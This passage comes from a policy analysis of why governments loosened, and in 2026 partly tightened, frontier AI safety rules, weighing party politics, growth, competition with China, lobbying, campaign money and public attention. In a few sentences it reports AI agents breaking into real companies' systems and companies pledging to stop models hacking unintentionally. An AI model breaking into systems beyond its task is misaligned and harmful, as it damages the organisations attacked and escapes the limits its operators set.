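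Party politics could still explain why the response was so mild. Biden had imposed a duty on developers before any model like Mythos existed, so a Democratic president might well have made the reviews compulsory. The parties could differ in how strict they are and still both become stricter after the same shock.

The structural explanation has a similar problem, because the pressure to grow and to stay ahead of China did not let up in April. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for cancelling the May order, but then signed an order anyway. Constant pressure cannot explain this change on its own, and the obvious candidate for what else changed is that the danger had become visible.

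Adding danger to the explanation risks making it fit any new policy, since one can usually find an alarming event beforehand. But if visible danger caused these measures, they should have dealt with the particular danger officials had just seen, and they did. The June order applies to models based only on their cyber abilities, while Biden's reporting duty also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The promise about unintended hacking came after AI agents had broken into real companies. Two episodes are not many, but they suggest that governments found it easier to retreat in 2025 partly because little of what they had feared in 2023 had happened yet.

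### Was it only national security?

Republicans can reasonably reply that they never changed their minds. In this view, they always supported protecting the country from cyberattacks and foreign rivals, and they still reject what Democrats called AI safety, which included bias and misinformation. The White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the June order alongside Trump's earlier deregulation. The Congressional Research Service also sees a continuing shift from safety to security, and the July 2025 action plan had already called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

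This explains the content of the new policy well but its timing less well. The action plan was already nine months old when Anthropic announced Mythos, and the agreements with three more companies followed within weeks of the announcement. People close to Trump also fought the order as something "doomers" wanted, which would be odd if it were settled Republican policy.

The reply also depends on a sharper distinction between safety and security than exists. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network is a way to prevent serious harm, whatever the government calls it. Companies that promise to stop their systems from hacking by accident are dealing with the problem of control that worried governments at Bletchley.

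Trump's officials left out bias, misinformation and most other social harms. So party seems to have affected which dangers the government took seriously, but a frightening enough model could still change a Republican government's position on the ones it did.

### How far could companies hold the government back?

The companies had more influence over general rules than over the emergency. They helped shorten the review period and keep it voluntary, but Anthropic could not stop the Commerce Department from blocking its models. A general rule gives every developer a reason to lobby, and officials can postpone it without immediate consequences. There is much less time for lobbying or delay when a model already on sale might help hackers break into government systems.

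Political donations are a poor guide to who won. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fund in 2025, according to The Straits Times, yet his company supported the order that Trump called off. Opponents of regulation may have succeeded because Trump already wanted what they asked for.

### Did the midterms matter?

Voters probably had little influence on the changes in the spring. The November elections were months away, Trump signed the June order without a ceremony, and his officials kept the framework secret, which was unlikely to win votes.

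The September accord looks much more like a response to public opinion. Trump announced it five weeks before the vote, when polls showed widespread worry about AI and both Republican and Democratic communities were resisting new data centres. He brought the chief executives onto the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour. He also promised that the companies would contribute to the towns where they built.

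The accord seems to have been for more than the election, because the administration could have dropped it on 4 November, but the task force set deadlines a month later. By then Democrats had won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January, which gave the companies and the White House a new reason to have auditors at work before anyone wrote a law requiring them.

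## Which shared pressure mattered: growth, competition or industry power?

The structural explanation covers at least three shared pressures that could lead a government of any party to loosen its rules: a weak economy, fear of falling behind other countries, and the power AI companies have over it. Ministers often cite growth and competition in the same speech and hardly ever admit to yielding to companies, so the rules they gave up are more useful than their speeches for telling these pressures apart.

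A government that wants growth has most reason to loosen rules on *using* AI, such as those for hiring software or medical devices, because most of the economic gain would come from ordinary firms and public services adopting it. A government that fears falling behind has reason to loosen rules on *developing* AI, at least if its country has AI developers. If companies have the power, we would expect governments to drop whatever rules the companies object to, and to become stricter when the companies stop objecting.

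### Weak growth and the promise of AI

When productivity stagnates, a government gets little extra tax revenue, while an ageing population needs more health care and pensions. It can raise taxes, borrow or cut services, but voters dislike all three. AI seems to offer an alternative, because if each worker produces more, revenue rises without higher tax rates. Ministers counting on that gain will see a rule that slows adoption as a cost to the budget.

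If slow growth caused the retreat, the governments of the slowest-growing economies should have retreated furthest. The table uses growth figures from the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2025.

| Government | Growth in 2024 | What it did with its AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.0% | Added narrow rules |
| United States | 2.8% | Revoked the reporting duty |
| South Korea | 2.0% | Kept its law, postponed fines |
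| Canada | 1.5% | Let its bill die and did not revive it |
| Britain | 1.1% | Dropped the promised testing law |
| European Union | 1.1% | Postponed high-risk duties, kept frontier duties |
| Australia | 1.0% | Dropped its guardrails |
| Japan | 0.1% | Dropped frontier rules, later took them up again |

China and South Korea give slight support to the expected pattern, since both grew quickly and did not retreat from AI safety. But the United States grew fastest of the rich economies and was the only one to remove a duty on frontier developers that was already in force. Productivity figures don't fit the pattern either. Output per hour rose by more than 2 per cent in the United States in 2024, while in Britain, Canada and Australia it was flat or falling.

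The timing of the retreat is also hard to explain by the need for growth alone. British productivity has been weak since 2008 and Japan's economy has been sluggish since the 1990s, so both governments already badly needed growth when they signed the Bletchley Declaration. The belief that AI could supply it grew afterwards. By mid-2025, as Kraus notes, OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and workplace studies were finding noticeable productivity gains. He also cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose by 10 percentage points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, and by 4 in the United States.

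The duties the EU chose to postpone fit the growth explanation well, since they affect banks, hospitals and employers rather than frontier developers. Britain's decision fits badly, because Labour's testing law would have put no duties on the developers' everyday customers, so dropping it did not make AI easier for them to use. Ministers could still have dropped the law for the sake of growth if they feared it would scare off investment in data centres, but then the pressure came from the companies' power to invest elsewhere.

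### Fear of falling behind

*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes how competition between countries could reinforce itself. Reddy, a researcher at the Indian policy centre Takshashila Institution, borrows the idea of "creative insecurity" from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. When a country feels threatened from abroad, its rival political groups set aside their quarrels and fund science and technology, which makes the country more capable. Other countries then feel threatened and do the same, which makes the first country feel even more threatened.

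The same anxiety makes governments unwilling to accept binding international commitments. The agreements they do reach are weak, so nobody feels reassured by them, and the anxiety continues. Reddy sees this in the summits from Bletchley to Delhi. (He also has the two most capable states walking away in Paris, which is not quite right. China signed that statement, and it was Britain that joined the United States in refusing.)

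This account is an attractive explanation of the parallel turn because it predicts that parties will converge, but it explains spending better than deregulation. A frightened government can build data centres and still require developers to test the models they train there. China, for example, has for years promoted AI heavily while introducing new rules for it.

### DeepSeek as a common shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. The model was nearly as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best public model, and far cheaper to use. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, a record for any company. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump donor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". CERRE attributes the changes of position in the EU, the United States and China to DeepSeek's success,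 the Draghi report and the incoming Trump administration.

A government that retreated from AI safety in the following weeks could have been reacting to the model, the new president or both, so the timing can't show which mattered.

DeepSeek did not start the retreat. France, Japan and Britain had all begun to move away from AI safety before R1 came out, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI before markets reacted to the model.

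DeepSeek may have had more effect on government spending, though it probably changed how leaders presented the money more than how much there was. Kraus counts efforts in France, the EU, China and the United States to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI during 2025. Much of this was for "sovereign AI", meaning computing power and models that a country controls itself. Macron announced his €109 billion two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell, and the Commission announced its €200 billion plan a day later, but deals of that size take months to arrange.

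Some governments responded with restrictions rather than looser rules. Within a few weeks, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, Australia banned it from government devices and South Korea suspended new downloads.

Competition also gives some countries much more reason to deregulate than others. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. He suggests that other democracies were reluctant to put safety first because they might fall even further behind. In a country with no frontier developer, however, a testing requirement falls on foreign companies. When Australia dropped its guardrails, it had no rival to OpenAI that could benefit.

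France is the strongest evidence that competition was a cause, because it changed its position within months of Mistral's founding. The United States is also strong evidence, because Trump officials repeatedly gave the race with China as their reason and acted accordingly. South Korea is evidence against this explanation, since the government kept its law even though Korean companies are building their own large models.

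### What technology companies spend on lobbying

Companies can influence a government by persuading it or by making it fear that they will invest or sell elsewhere, but only persuasion costs money and leaves records.

The digital industry's declared lobbying spending in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to figures from two campaign groups in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Spending grew by €16 million in the two years when the EU was writing the AI Act and by €38 million in the next two, when it began to loosen the Act. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower total of €73 million because it counts only the 23 largest technology spenders. Their spending was 57.8 per cent higher than in 2020, and Meta alone declared over €10 million.

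Eleven large technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in Washington in the first half of 2026, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists, roughly three for every five members of Congress. Spending rose much faster among firms that specialise in AI. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Four years earlier, none of the three had a federal lobbyist.

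These lobbying totals cover tax, privacy, competition law and many other issues as well as AI. They also do not show whether lobbying influenced policy or the prospect of new policy prompted the lobbying. American spending rose fastest in the summer of 2026, when the White House was becoming more interested in safety, and companies spend more when they expect regulation. A large lobbying budget could therefore be a sign that the industry is worried.

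Access to policymakers is better evidence of industry power than lobbying spending. While preparing its Digital Omnibus, the Commission held five workshops on problems with existing rules. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. The Commission would therefore have heard a lot about the cost of complying with the AI Act and very little from people a hiring system might unfairly reject.

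Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* treats the omnibus's similarity to the industry's arguments as a sign that the Commission was giving in. This is weaker evidence, because Draghi had already made many of the same arguments. Meta organised an open letter, "EU needs AI", less than two weeks after his report was published, so in that instance it was following the Commission's own adviser. Meta also complained afterwards that the omnibus "falls significantly short".

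### The letter from 46 chief executives

Until the summer of 2025, most of the lobbying against the AI Act had come from American companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. In early July, the heads of 46 European companies and associations signed an open letter asking the Commission to suspend the Act for two years. The signatories included the leaders of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips.

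Their appeal, quoted in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), combined all three pressures. They warned that complex rules threatened "the development of European champions", a concern about competition, and every industry's ability to use AI at scale, a concern about growth. The signatories also had industry power as employers of hundreds of thousands of Europeans, so a commissioner could not easily dismiss them as foreign lobbyists.

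The Commission refused a pause at first. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland had already raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June and that the Czech government wanted one of at least two years. Four months after the letter, the Commission proposed a delay. In the end, the executives got a shorter pause than they wanted for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models.

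Most of the signatories use AI rather than develop frontier models, and the rules the EU postponed were those for users. We would expect this if European employers had more influence in Brussels than OpenAI or Google. But late standards and restless governments were also reasons for the same delay, so the letter may only have made an existing idea respectable.

### Companies that asked for rules

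AI companies have differed over regulation, and their positions have changed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, as the AI Now Institute points out, his company was lobbying against SB 1047, a California safety bill. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs.

In 2026 OpenAI changed its position again. In June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal framework built on the state laws and a stronger CAISI. In August it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, although an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) doubted that safety was its only motive. Rules that a large company can afford may keep smaller rivals out. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, the company's Chris Lehane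 wrote that faster AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

Congress had passed no binding rules by early December, though it should have if lobbying controlled policy. One possible reason is that OpenAI asked for national rules, and companies that want a single federal standard disagree with many Democrats about whether states may go further. Another possible reason is that the companies, like most lobbies, are better at stopping laws than at getting them passed.

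Jonathan Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, but a company that has just asked for mandatory rules in the United States is not very likely to abandon a market for introducing similar ones. It might still object to a second, different set of tests, or fear that fifty other countries would follow. Narayan, the AI minister, was more open to regulation than Reynolds and said the government would consider requiring tests before release if existing safeguards failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*.

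Britain's refusal may depend more on what ministers expect companies to do than on anything the companies have threatened. Lindblom's theory allows for this, since a government that expects to lose investment doesn't need to be threatened. If so, the government could be wrong about that risk and never find out.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a network of campaign funds that wants light regulation and a federal standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said in April 2026 it had raised over $140 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a campaign finance tracker, accounts for $80.8 million. One affiliated group does not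 have to name its donors and has different rules for reporting its income.

By the tracker's count, the network spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28 per cent supported Democrats. The network spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

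This money cannot have caused the retreat of early 2025, because Leading the Future did not exist until that August, but it could have helped to prevent a reversal of that retreat. A politician who sees $8 million spent against one state legislator may decide to leave frontier AI alone. That effect would be hard to detect, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. The network's advertisements against Bores were running while Kathy Hochul weakened his bill, though her reasons were different.

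The money worked poorly once voters were paying attention. The most the network spent on a competitive race in November was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency funds spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates.

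The AI funds' managers seem to have expected this. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that less than a week before the election, only 5 per cent of the funds' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The funds put most of their later money into safe seats, where the candidates would win anyway and might be grateful for the support.

### What the public wanted

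Most voters wanted AI regulated even as governments retreated from AI safety. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in the months around Trump's election. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. In Britain, a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 per cent of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 per cent two years before.

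In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI quickly with fewer rules. Eighty per cent, including large majorities in both parties, chose the rules, and 9 per cent chose speed. The question's explicit trade-off matters because it is easy to favour regulation when no drawback is mentioned.

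So the retreat was not a response to voters' demands. Governments could ignore these majorities because hardly anyone voted on the subject. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and common answers are the economy, immigration and the government. In 2024 and 2025, at most about 1% named technology of any kind.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained how this helps business in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. Managers in all four countries usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed.

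On his account, politicians gain no votes by mastering a technical subject that voters ignore, so they defer to managers, who understand it well and care about it a great deal. Journalists depend on the same managers for information. Officials and companies then settle the details in expert committees that few outsiders follow. Executive pay was no less technical, but it angered voters, so politicians could win support by opposing the managers.

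For AI, the argument predicts that a government will be tough on the harms voters notice and give way on those they don't. Several governments did this. The EU banned "nudifier" tools in the same law that postponed its high-risk duties. Labour banned AI-made intimate images and dropped its testing bill. Australia kept teenagers off social media in the month it abandoned its guardrails, and American states of both parties passed laws on chatbots and children while few regulated frontier models. Because the companies, the economy and the foreign rivals were the same within each pair, these cases are better evidence than any comparison between countries. But the measures also differ in what they cost companies, since a ban on nudifiers costs a serious AI company little.

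Culpepper's argument also explains why party mattered so little. Left and right parties have reason to compete over an issue only when it affects how people vote.

In 2023, newspapers carried warnings of human extinction from frontier AI on their front pages, and politicians responded with a summit and an executive order. But most voters never ranked the subject above rent or healthcare, and when the headlines faded there was no organised group of voters to defend the new measures. Reddy calls public pressure a "lagging brake" because people demand rules only after harm becomes visible, and by then the industry and its lobbying have grown.

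In 2026 AI regulation became a prominent public issue, at least in the United States. Campaign funds avoided contested races while spending on lobbyists rose, which is roughly what Culpepper would expect from companies that do better when the public isn't paying attention. Companies also had more to lobby about, with at least 99 AI bills before Congress. Public First's $15 million for Bores shows that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

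### Had the dangers failed to appear?

A simpler explanation is that governments changed their minds without being pressured. Experts warned of catastrophe in 2023, two years passed without one, and ministers reasonably concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives this view some support by arguing that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to adapt.

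Failed predictions of danger cannot explain France's retreat, which began a week after Bletchley, before any prediction had had time to fail. They also do not easily explain which rules governments chose to loosen. Governments following the evidence would have loosened rules on dangers that had not materialised and kept those on harms that had. The EU did nearly the opposite. It loosened rules on hiring and lending, where unfairness is a familiar problem, and kept its frontier duties, which are meant to prevent disasters that had never happened. The British institute likewise dropped its work on bias and kept studying the risk of biological weapons.

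The experts' evidence was not becoming more reassuring either. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody had yet died, but a government responding to the evidence would have noticed that the models were getting closer to what people had feared.

The events of 2026 are the best support for this view, because Washington and Tokyo became stricter once models could break into real systems. But those events also drew more public attention to AI, so Culpepper's argument predicts the change too. The two explanations can be tested against each other when experts see a danger that the public does not, as was briefly the case with Mythos. Officials signed testing agreements within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, months before AI became a major issue in the midterms, which suggests that they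 were responding to the danger itself. Britain suggests the opposite, because ministers announced that the danger had arrived and still declined to legislate.

### How strong is the case for each pressure?

The evidence that competition mattered is strongest for France in 2023 and the United States in 2025, where the government had a developer to protect or a race to win. The evidence from Britain and Australia is consistent with competition but doesn't show that it mattered, because their rules would have affected mainly foreign companies. Canada falls in between because it has a developer, Cohere, that makes AI models for businesses, but its government talked mostly about adopting AI.

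Nearly every government gave economic growth as a reason, and the British and European growth plans predate Trump's return. This is good evidence that growth was a motive, but it does little to show how much that motive mattered. Growth rates do not predict which governments retreated, and weak growth was just as pressing in 2023.

Lobbying clearly affects the details of policy. It weakened Trump's 2026 order on testing, and it probably widened the EU's omnibus. There is much less evidence that it started any government's retreat. Companies' power to withhold models or investment could plausibly influence governments in small markets, but this influence is almost impossible to observe unless a minister admits to it, as Reynolds did.

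Low public attention was probably a condition for all of this rather than a pressure itself. It is also the factor best supported by comparison, because in the same months the same governments acted differently on subjects that drew a lot of public attention than on those that drew little.

The pressures are hard to count separately because companies promote the fears that governments then act on. Andreessen compared DeepSeek to Sputnik in January 2025, and by August he was paying for a campaign against state AI laws. He may well have believed both that America could lose the race and that regulation would slow it down. Even so, if a minister loosened a rule after hearing this argument, competition and lobbying could both be accurate explanations.
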